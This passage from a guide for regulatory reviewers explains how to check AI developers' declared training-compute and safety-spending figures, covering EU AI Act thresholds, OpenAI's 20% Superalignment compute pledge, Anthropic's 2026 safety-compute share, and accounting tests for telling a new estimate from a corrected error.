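One of the Commission's own examples also falls in this zone, or beyond it. The guidelines describe an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture formula gives that total only if the model processed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. *UberWeb* gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, with 9 trillion tokens. If the Commission's model processed a similar number of tokens, its two estimates would differ by a factor of twelve and fail the tenfold test. Utilisation far below 50% could explain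 some of this difference, as could GPU-hours spent running a larger teacher model, which the architecture formula does not count.

The reviewer should ask the developer to explain a gap in this zone and should not treat it as a sign of dishonesty. It helps to check first that both estimates cover the same work. In *Scaling with Collapse*, the figure for Gemma-3-12b rises from 1.34 × 10^24 to 5.80 × 10^24 FLOP when it includes training and running the teacher model, so scope alone accounts for a factor of 4.3. The developer can then replace assumed utilisation with measured speed and the simple formula with a detailed one. Any gap that is still unexplained matters more than the original ratio, especially if the two estimates lie on different sides of the threshold.

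Erben and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure, an average that leans towards the smaller one. For estimates of 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 7.3 × 10^24, while the ordinary average is 2.2 × 10^25. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would then need to understate only one of its two estimates. The Commission's guidelines do not use this rule, and a reviewer is better off keeping the two estimates separate.

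Close agreement can mislead as well, because of the way developers usually calculate utilisation. In NVIDIA's benchmarking guide, it is the number of operations the model needs for one training step, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time:

U = operations per step ÷ (N × H × time per step)

If a developer puts this U into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving the operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. This is the same as the architecture-based estimate, so a wrong parameter count would affect both results equally and they would still match. The comparison is informative only when the GPU-hours come from a separate source, as they did for Llama.

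Even then, the comparison cannot expose a developer that falsifies both sets of inputs. Suppose the invented model really has 100 billion parameters, processed 17.8 trillion tokens and used 7.43 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Both formulas give 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead declares 13.3 trillion tokens and 5.56 million GPU-hours, both give 8.0 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures does not detect fraudulent reporting, and that to verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Without that access, the reviewer needs evidence that did not pass through the people who prepared the declaration, such as cloud and cluster records.

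### Energy use and outside estimates

The reviewer can also estimate the GPU-hours by dividing the energy used in training by the power each chip drew, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could do this with the energy figure that providers must include in their technical documentation.

The check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. Annex XI of the AI Act also accepts an estimate, which a developer may have calculated from the GPU-hours. On Meta's model card, for example, all three Llama 3.1 models have emissions of about 290 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per million GPU-hours, because Meta calculated the emissions from the hours and the chips' rated power of 700 watts. Working backwards would only return the same hours. Rated power is also a rough guide to real consumption. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta warned that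 actual power varies with utilisation and that its calculation left out cooling and network equipment, according to the passage reproduced in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Press figures are even riskier. Notebookcheck estimated the electricity for Llama 3.1 405B at over 11 gigawatt-hours, but at 700 watts per chip, the 39.3 million GPU-hours in the same article would use 27.5 gigawatt-hours.

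A metered electricity figure could distinguish between two of the explanations in the invented case. Suppose each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the servers and cooling. If the developer used 5.56 million GPU-hours and achieved higher utilisation than expected, the meter should show roughly 5.6 gigawatt-hours, or somewhat more, since busier chips draw more power. If the developer left a cluster out of the spreadsheet, it used 7.43 million GPU-hours and the meter should show about 7.4 gigawatt-hours. The reviewer would need to know the power per chip fairly well, because an error of a third would hide the difference.

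Outside organisations publish their own compute estimates. The largest public collection is Epoch AI's database, which covers over 3,700 machine learning models according to its *AI scaling* page. When a developer discloses too little for a precise figure, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval, a range it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the database's confidence ratings now follow the same kind of interval. A reviewer should check whether a declared figure falls within the range and ignore how far it lies from the middle.

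These ranges are wide because the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's assumption of 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training, which it made for models trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, alone makes the highest estimate 2.3 times the lowest. The same assumption would give 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama's GPU-hours, with Meta's own figure at the very top. For the 5.56 million GPU-hours in the invented case, it gives 3.0 × 10^24 to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both of the developer's figures. An efficient developer can honestly exceed an outsider's range, but this one should have measurements to support its claim of 53.5% utilisation. That is within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues call typical, but higher than anything Meta reported for Llama 3.

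Outside estimates are also less independent than they appear if they use the developer's published parameter and token counts. Agreement then shows only that the declared compute is consistent with those counts.

Erben and colleagues describe a method that needs none of these inputs. Larger training runs produce better models in a fairly regular way, so a regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its test results. Meta used the same relationship in reverse for Llama 3, predicting the large model's score on a science test from runs thousands of times smaller. The prediction was only slightly too low. But Meta calibrated it with its own small runs, which an outsider lacks. A developer with better data or a good teacher model can also reach the same score with less compute. The method is too imprecise to decide whether a model is just above or below 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues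 suggest it for spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold.

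## Recalculate the safety-spending figure

The formula 6 × P × D gives a developer's training compute, but there is no such formula for its safety spending. Two engineers working from the same chip logs should reach similar totals for training but can reach very different ones for safety, because they must first decide which work counts as safety and what unit to measure it in.

Suppose a developer spends $900 million a year on computing and $300 million on research staff, and safety work gets 2% of the computing budget and 15% of the staff budget. The company could truthfully report either percentage, or say that safety gets about 5% of the two budgets combined. A low compute share does not prove neglect, since some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. Anthropic included that caveat with its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now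 leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

### One allocation, four shares

Even with compute as the only unit, the result depends on what the developer includes. Suppose a company's records for one year show this:

| Work | Share of all compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | 2% | 2% |
| Testing before release | 3% | 5% |
| Part of post-training | 8% | 13% |
| Security and monitoring | 5% | 18% |

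The company could measure everything correctly and still make a case for declaring 2%, 5%, 13% or 18%. Release testing finds dangerous behaviour, but a company would do some of it anyway to avoid selling a bad product. Security keeps criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

Post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after pre-training, is the hardest item to divide between safety and other spending. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this among the current techniques for aligning AI, or making it follow human intent, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell.

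In the example, all post-training takes 16% of compute, and the company attributes half of that, 8%, to safety, which brings its declared total to 18%. If it counted only the compute it would save by dropping the safety examples, perhaps 3%, the total would be 13%. If it counted all post-training, the total would be 26%. If it excluded anything that served both purposes equally, the total might be 10%.

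Anthropic followed the strictest of these rules when it published a safety share in September 2026. If compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Reuters reporter Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, and they want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track what really improves a model.

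A strict rule for counting shared work as safety spending makes the safety share harder to inflate, but it understates real protection, because much of what stops a chatbot from helping a criminal comes from post-training. If the rule also counts a batch of work in full when more than half of it is safety, and otherwise not at all, a small change of judgement can add or remove the whole batch. The reviewer should therefore ask for shared work to be listed on a separate line, with the rule beside it, so that readers can apply a different one.

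The denominator matters as much. If a company uses 40% of its compute for research and development and the rest to serve customers, safety research and testing that take 5% of all compute take 12.5% of R&D compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, includes a made-up example of the kind of breakdown companies would publish. In it, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute and other R&D, such as safety research, takes 4%, which is about 6% of R&D compute. Adding another 4% for safeguard classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, brings the total to 8% of all compute.

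The numerator and denominator must also cover the same activities. If a company counts monitoring customer traffic as safety, its total has to include serving customers, not just research. Both figures should also be in the same unit. If a safety team has 3% of the GPU-hours but its chips run at a third of the speed of the company's other chips, it has only about 1% of the FLOP.

### Pledge, budget and outturn

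A developer might pledge 10% of its compute to safety in January, budget 6%, and find in December that its safety teams used 4%, which is the outturn. The outturn may be below the budget for innocent reasons, such as late chip deliveries or slow hiring, or because managers took the chips back for a product launch. A team that reserves 1,000 chips and runs them half the time uses only half the capacity it reserved, so the developer should say whether its figure counts reserved or used capacity.

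If the developer spent 4% on safety, it made a false report if it said it had spent 10%, but it broke a promise if it said in January that it would spend 10%. A broken promise can come from a change of plan or a shortage of money, and it does not show that anyone misstated a fact. The promise was deceptive only if the people who made it did not mean to keep it or knew they could not, and showing that takes evidence from the time they made it.

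A sentence such as "we remain committed to 10%" falls between the two. It sounds like a progress report but gives no figure for actual spending. The reviewer should ask how much the developer has spent so far.

A single year's outturn says little about the trend, and a comparison with earlier years works only if the definition stays fixed. Suppose the company in the table first declares research and testing alone, and a year later adds post-training:

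| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | 2% | 1.5% |
| Testing before release | 3% | 2.5% |
| Part of post-training | 8% | 9% |
| **Declared share** | **5%** | **13%** |
| Research and testing only, both years | 5% | 4% |
| With post-training, both years | 13% | 13% |

The declared share more than doubles, but it falls or stays flat when both years are counted the same way. Companies that change an accounting policy normally restate the earlier year's accounts for this reason, and a reviewer should ask for the same here. The restatement should give amounts as well as percentages. If the company's total compute doubled while the safety share fell from 5% to 4%, the compute spent on safety would still have risen by 60%.

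A usable safety figure therefore needs a written definition, amounts for both the numerator and the denominator, a rule for counting shared work, and figures for earlier years calculated on the same basis. The industry's best-known safety-spending figure had none of these.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

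The sentence leaves the amount, timetable and recipient of the compute unclear. "Secured to date" refers to computing capacity as of July 2023, but OpenAI did not state how much it had or whether the total included contracted capacity that suppliers had yet to deliver. "Over the next four years" sets an end date but no timetable. OpenAI announced the team and the compute for "this effort" in a single sentence, which suggests that the team would get the compute. In a later passage, however, it assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute.

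The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn (2024), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. According to these sources, senior managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. One source said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or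 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, but another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

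Two months later, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its pledge and what steps it was taking. If it did not plan to, they wanted to know what percentage it was giving to safety research. They described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" for "research on AI safety". That wording left out the July 2023 baseline and widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general.

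OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). In his letter, he kept the reference to resources that OpenAI had already secured, but said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman similarly wrote, in a social media post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces, that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the ...".

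Altman's version gives no date for the denominator, which makes the promise sound larger, and counts all safety efforts in the numerator, which makes it much easier to keep. OpenAI was right that the 2023 announcement did not reserve the compute for one team. But the announcement also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20% changes the definition. In the invented allocation above, the same change would raise a company's figure from 2% to 18% with no change in how it used its compute.

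The new wording may reflect a real change of plan. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman set out an approach that, in Kahn's account, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. A company may reasonably change its mind about which research is useful, but it should then say that it has replaced the old commitment, rather than write "As we said last July," which implies that the commitment is the same.

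In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises it, and *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes its passage on the pledge. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. According to the article, the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.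 Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool", so some employees may have stayed because of it.

### Testing the innocent reading

The 20% and the 1% to 2% are shares of different totals, so they do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023, while *The New Yorker*'s sources gave a share of the company's total compute, which was probably growing fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the July 2023 stock provides 100 units of compute a year and the company's total has since tripled to 300.

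| Reading of the pledge | Units in a year | Share of the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, as the total grows | 60 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in every year | 20 | 6.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in every year | 5 | 1.7% |
| 1% or 2% of the 2023 stock at first, most of the rest in the fourth year | 1 to 2 | 0.3% to 0.7% |

If OpenAI meant 5% a year, it could have given alignment 1.7% of its compute and been on schedule. On the last reading, the reported 1% to 2% of a tripled total would have put it ahead of schedule.

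However, the 5% reading needs very fast growth. If compute tripled at a steady rate over the team's ten months, it averaged about 1.8 times the starting level, and 5 units would be 2.7% of that average. For the share to average 2%, compute would have had to grow about fivefold in ten months, and for 1%, about fourteenfold. If the sources were describing the team's last weeks rather than all ten months, a threefold rise would be enough to put the share between 1% and 2%.

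Some of the reported facts fit the innocent reading better than they first appear to. Chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would be among its older ones a year later, so work on an old cluster is consistent with the literal promise. Managers would also have refused requests for more compute from a team that had used up a 5% quota. Kahn's sources measured the team's compute against the July 2023 stock, so later growth in OpenAI's compute can't explain the shortfall. But a team on 5% a year would also have been far from 20%.

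Murati's reported remark is much harder to reconcile with this reading. If the promise amounted to 5% of an old stock each year and OpenAI was keeping it, she had no reason to call it unrealistic and could have told Leike that his team was getting its share. Her remark makes sense if she understood the pledge to be much larger than the allocation. But it comes from a journalist's account of a private conversation, which is weaker evidence than a written message.

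The innocent reading also fails to explain why the team did not know its own quota. If OpenAI had planned to allocate 5% a year, or a large share in the fourth year, it would presumably have told the two people in charge of the work. OpenAI also did not use this defence when the senators asked. It could have replied that the pledge covered a fixed stock, and said how much it had spent and how much remained. Kwon and Altman instead relied on a wider definition of safety, and neither said how much OpenAI had spent so far.

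A reviewer with access to OpenAI's files could probably settle the matter with a handful of documents:

- the calculation behind the 20%, with any definition that managers approved before 5 July 2023;
- a list of the compute that OpenAI owned or had under contract on that date;
- the quarterly compute budgets and the replies to the team's flex requests;
- usage logs by team, project and chip type;
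- whatever Kwon's staff used to check that the company was upholding the promise.

The last of these matters most for telling a broken promise from a false report. The former employees' accounts are good evidence that the team got far less compute than its members expected. They are weaker evidence of the exact share, since Kahn's sources and *The New Yorker*'s may overlap in a team this small, and they provide little evidence of how much compute other OpenAI teams used for alignment. OpenAI's replies didn't state how much compute was actually used, so they contain no figure that a reviewer could prove wrong. Kwon's statement that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment is the most open to challenge. If his staff had a worksheet showing that alignment work across the company was on track to use 20% of the 2023 stock, the statement was defensible, though hard to reconcile with the original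 announcement. If nobody had checked, it was careless, and if they had checked and found a large shortfall, it was misleading.

The four years end in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say that most of the compute is still to come, and delivering it will take a smaller share of capacity as the company's total compute grows. If its total compute in the last year is ten times the July 2023 level, the whole 20% would take 2% of that year's capacity.

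### Figures published in 2026

Anthropic's share is more recent and much better defined. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives compute allocation as one of three measures that would help outsiders follow AI development. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in a sample week, from 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Safety here included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

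The figure has a stated denominator, a list of activities and a rule for shared work, and it describes actual use instead of a promise. Its main weakness is that it covers only one week. If the company tested a new model before release that week, the safety share could be twice that of the week after. Anthropic also chose the week and classified the work itself. It plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor these measures, and their findings would be stronger evidence than the company's own calculation.

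The two percentages allow a small consistency check. If safety took 12% of AI-driven research compute and 6% of all research compute, then AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, because 12% of any larger share would be more than 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety took 4% of the remaining compute. A reviewer could compare these figures with Anthropic's records of how much research its AI agents perform.

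Some of these details disappeared within weeks. In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The original figure covered only research compute, and it counted a range of safety research, not just monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treated the 12% as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work. Soni, Infobae and Business Today all describe it as the share of AI-driven work devoted to safety, so EconoTimes is probably wrong. A reviewer who found these versions in a file might suspect that Anthropic had revised its figure, although only the reporting had changed.

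Anthropic's published accounts don't give enough detail to convert the 6% into dollars. Its draft share prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relies on a Reuters review of the document. The draft warned investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff, and that the returns on it are unclear. The company's public filing of 26 October 2026 reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Applying the 6% to that whole bill, which gives $537 million, would be wrong because the bill also pays for the computing power that serves customers. If research took half of the bill, the result would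 be about $270 million, which would still assume that one week in July was typical of six months.

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would make such figures easier to verify. In the longer version of their plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log every workload in GPU-hours, with the user, chip type, model and data, before sorting it into capability work and other work. An independent auditor would check the result. Because the log is made before the work is classified, a reviewer could recalculate earlier years under a new definition. Dean and Larsen accept that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than most of the safety shares a reviewer would want to check.

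AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* deals with shared work differently, by proposing that companies be required to give safety a minimum share of compute and, with limited exceptions, to publish all the code and results from that work. A company would then have little reason to label commercially valuable research as safety work, because its competitors could read it, and auditors would not have to judge each project's purpose. The exceptions weaken the proposal, because some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help to build a weapon, is dangerous to publish, and a company could claim the same exception for research that it wants to keep from its rivals.

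## Decide whether the revision is a new estimate or a corrected mistake

Recalculating a declared figure shows how far it was off. The reviewer then has to decide whether the developer could have known better at the time. Regulators have no detailed test for this in AI, but accountants have one, because companies often revise published numbers and investors need to know why.

### The accounting test

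*International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) distinguishes a new estimate from a corrected mistake. It comes from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards most countries outside the United States use. Under IAS 8, a company changes an estimate when circumstances change or when it gains new information or experience. It corrects a "prior period error" when it earlier failed to use, or misused, reliable information that was available when it approved its accounts for publication and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain and take into account.

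Suppose a manufacturer sets aside money for warranty repairs because it expects 2% of its machines to fail. If an unforeseen fault appears the next year and 3% fail, the company changes its estimate. If its test reports had already pointed to 3% when it approved the accounts, the 2% was an error.

The company also treats the two differently in its accounts. It applies a new estimate from the date of the change and leaves its earlier accounts unchanged, because they were right given what it knew at the time. If it finds a material error, it restates the earlier figures as if the error had never happened, and discloses its nature and size. The American rule, ASC 250, makes nearly the same distinction. Under ASC 250, an error comes from a mathematical mistake, a misapplied accounting principle, or the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared its statements.

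The IASB's definition of "error" includes fraud as well as arithmetical mistakes, wrongly applied policies, oversights and misread facts. A company restates its accounts to correct a prior-period error whether a bookkeeper forgot an invoice or a director hid it. A reviewer who classifies a revision as a corrected mistake has therefore found only that the developer could have given the right number. The reviewer needs other evidence to determine whether anyone meant to give the wrong one.

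EU guidance already makes a similar distinction for providers that have persuaded the Commission that their model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, these providers must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The second case covers both mistakes and deception, as "error" does in accounting.

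### From accounts to compute

The reviewer should classify each part of a revision separately, because a single revision can contain both a new estimate and a corrected mistake.

| Part of the revision | New estimate | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer added the work to its plans after the declaration | The work was already done or planned, and the rules required it |
| Inputs | A measurement replaced a sensible assumption | The measurement was already on file |
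| Method | Better records became available later | The old method never suited the model |
| Arithmetic | Never | Always |

For example, a developer might revise its utilisation figure from an assumed 40% to a measured 44%. This is a new estimate if it gave the first figure before training started, and a corrected mistake if its logs already showed 44% when it gave that figure.

Accountants have a third category, a change of accounting policy, which resembles a scope change that nobody could have foreseen. If the Commission took an item off its list of exclusions, a developer's compute figure could rise without any mistake or new measurement. A company that changes its own definition of safety spending is also changing a policy. IAS 8 would require it to restate earlier years, as usual, and to explain why the new policy gives readers better information. But a developer that switches from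 a count the rules never allowed to the one they required is correcting an error, because it applied the rules wrongly the first time.

Under IAS 8, a company that can't tell whether it has changed a policy or an estimate treats the change as one of estimate. A reviewer shouldn't apply this rule when it's unclear whether a revision is a new estimate or a corrected error. The IASB has no such presumption for those cases, and a developer with poor records would benefit most from one.

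### What a developer knows at each stage

A developer's ability to predict a model's final compute depends on how far the project has progressed. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which the developer learns more about that figure. They describe the uncertainty at each point in words, from "very high uncertainty" to "complete certainty", but give no percentages. The last column below is therefore a rule of thumb for reviewers and has no official standing.

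| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Excusable error in measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size, most compute available | A factor of two or more |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough model size, amount of data | Up to a factor of two |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | About 50% |
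| 4. Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed | About 30% |
| 5. Start of training | First day | First measurements of real chip use | 10% to 20% |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Full records | Up to about 10% |

The early allowances are large because errors multiply. At point 2, a developer that underestimates both the number of parameters and the number of tokens by a fifth will use over 50% more compute than it estimated. By point 4 it has fixed both numbers, and the main unknowns are how efficiently the chips will run and for how long. The 30% allowance at point 4 is the Commission's own margin. Once training starts, the developer can measure chip use directly, but it may still decide to extend the run.

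The allowance isn't zero even at point 6. Erben and colleagues' table shows complete certainty at the end of training, but they stress elsewhere that both methods of calculation give only approximations. A developer with full records should still be able to explain most of a 10% gap.

These allowances cover measurement errors, not omissions. A developer at point 2 may misjudge how much compute its reinforcement learning will need, but if it plans to do that work, it must include an estimate in the total. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, providers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. A developer that relied on the narrower draft can explain its omission, but that explanation became weak once the final text was published.

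Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the regulator at point 4. By then, they write, a developer would have the chip allocation and expected efficiency for each phase of training, the method and assumptions behind its estimate, and its shortest and longest scenarios for the run's length. A reviewer can use this as a list of what a competent developer would have had on file. For example, if the developer had reserved chips for a second phase, someone in the company knew about that phase.

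The dates in the table are less reliable than the order of the points. Developers keep their processes largely private, so Erben and colleagues inferred the timings from limited public information and from how companies generally plan large investments. One passage in their summary puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, while the table puts it at most two weeks before. The reviewer should date each point from the developer's own documents, such as the contract or the internal approval that committed the chips.

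The six points also describe a single large training run. If a developer updates a model continuously, training may have no clear start or end, and a developer that adds a big round of post-training to an existing model can move from idea to finished run much faster. Each later stage needs its own timeline. On the same day, a developer may have complete records for pre-training and only a rough plan for reinforcement learning, so an error of a factor of two can be excusable for reinforcement learning but not for pre-training.

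### Three versions of the invented case

In the invented case, the developer finishes pre-training on 30 May and declares 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on 10 June. On 1 July it raises the figure to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, with a letter explaining that the new total "adds synthetic data and reinforcement learning". Suppose that the developer generated the synthetic data, which is private, for use in the reinforcement learning, so that the two items form one programme of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The three versions below differ only in the developer's internal documents.

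| Date | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Training plan ends with pre-training | Training plan includes the programme, estimates its compute and reserves chips | As in B |
| 8 June | Spreadsheet matches the plan | Spreadsheet has no row for the programme | In a memo, a manager tells staff to leave the programme out to keep the total below 10^25 |
| 10 June | Developer declares 8.0 × 10^24 | The same | The same |
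| 24 June | Managers approve the programme after a rival releases a better model | An engineer notices the missing row | An engineer asks about the missing row |
| 1 July | Developer declares 1.07 × 10^25 | The same | The same |
| Right figure on 10 June | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Accounting class | New estimate | Corrected mistake | Corrected mistake |

In version A, the first declaration was correct when the developer made it, because the developer couldn't have included a programme it had not yet planned. The new figure applies from 24 June, when the managers' decision made it likely that the model would cross the threshold. The developer then has two weeks, until 8 July, to notify the Commission, and it meets that deadline. It can't avoid the higher total by calling the improved model a new one, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after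 the large pre-training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life.

In version B, the plan had been on file for more than three months when the developer made its declaration. The developer should restate the figure for 10 June, and the reviewer should recalculate the deadlines. If the March plan already put the total at 1.07 × 10^25, the notification was arguably due by 16 March, about fifteen weeks before it arrived. The developer could reply that the two weeks run from when the crossing "becomes known", and that nobody had added up the rows. This is a weak defence because the Commission's guidelines refer to what a provider can reasonably foresee and instruct it to calculate the total before training starts.

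The engineer who filled in the spreadsheet may never have seen the plan. That helps show the engineer acted honestly, but the revision is still a corrected mistake rather than a new estimate, because the company made the declaration and the plan was available to it.

Version C has the same correct figure, missed deadline and accounting class as version B. Only the memo of 8 June shows that version C is concealment rather than an oversight. If the manager had given the instruction in person, the file would look exactly like version B. A reviewer who finds only a plan and a missing row has therefore established a mistake, but should not infer a hidden instruction from the gap or certify that there was none.

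Real cases will often fall between A and B. For example, engineers might have proposed the programme and booked the chips by 10 June, but managers had not yet signed the approval. A developer that wanted to declare a low figure could delay the signature until after the declaration, so the reviewer should give more weight to what the company had already committed than to the date on the approval form. If the company had reserved chips for July, assigned staff and begun generating data, it knew that the work was likely. If the programme was just one of five proposals on a list, leaving it out was reasonable.

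The reviewer should also hesitate to accept version A in its pure form, where the original plan made no allowance for post-training. Such a plan would be odd, because nearly all commercial models go through some post-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model for post-training. A developer is more likely to have planned a small programme, counted it, and later decided on a much larger one. In that case, the small programme would belong in the first figure, and only the increase would be a new estimate.

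### When a small error matters

Accountants restate only material errors. Under the international definition in IAS Plus' *IAS 8 — Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the accounts' main users. For a compute declaration under the AI Act, the main user is the AI Office, and its most important decision is whether the model belongs to the systemic-risk class.

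The percentage difference between two compute figures is a poor guide to whether the model's class changes. If a developer declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total is 1.01 × 10^25, the 2% error puts the model in the wrong class. The 19% gap between the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B doesn't affect its class.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, dealt with the same problem in company accounts. Many companies and auditors treated a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the agency's staff rejected exclusive reliance on such benchmarks. There is no "safe harbor" below 5%, as FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* puts it, and a company has to consider all the circumstances. Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* lists several that can make a small misstatement material. Four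 of them carry over to AI developers' figures:

- **Compliance:** the misstatement affects whether the company meets a regulatory requirement. An error that moves a model across 10^25 FLOP does exactly this.
- **Precision:** the figure comes from something the company could measure precisely. A 5% error matters more after training, with the logs on file, than in a forecast.
- **Trends:** the misstatement hides a change over time. If a developer's safety share fell from 5% to 4% and it declares 5% again, an error of one percentage point hides the decline.
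- **Expectations:** the misstatement hides a failure to meet what analysts expected. A missed pledge is similar. A developer that promised 10% and spent 9.6% makes a small error if it reports 10%, but readers will believe that it kept its promise.

The bulletin is an interpretation by SEC staff, not an SEC rule, and it has no authority over AI declarations. But its reasoning has lasted well. At a meeting in the bulletin's 25th year, experts including its main architect, Lynn Turner, saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

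The history behind the bulletin also bears on the Commission's 30% margin. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* reproduces a complaint by Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, about companies that deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them too small to matter. A developer does the same if it declares a figure it knows is too low and relies on the 30% to cover the difference. Under IAS 8, even an immaterial error breaks the rules if the company made it on purpose to present itself in a particular way. By analogy, the manager in version C couldn't excuse the instruction by showing that the missing programme was small.

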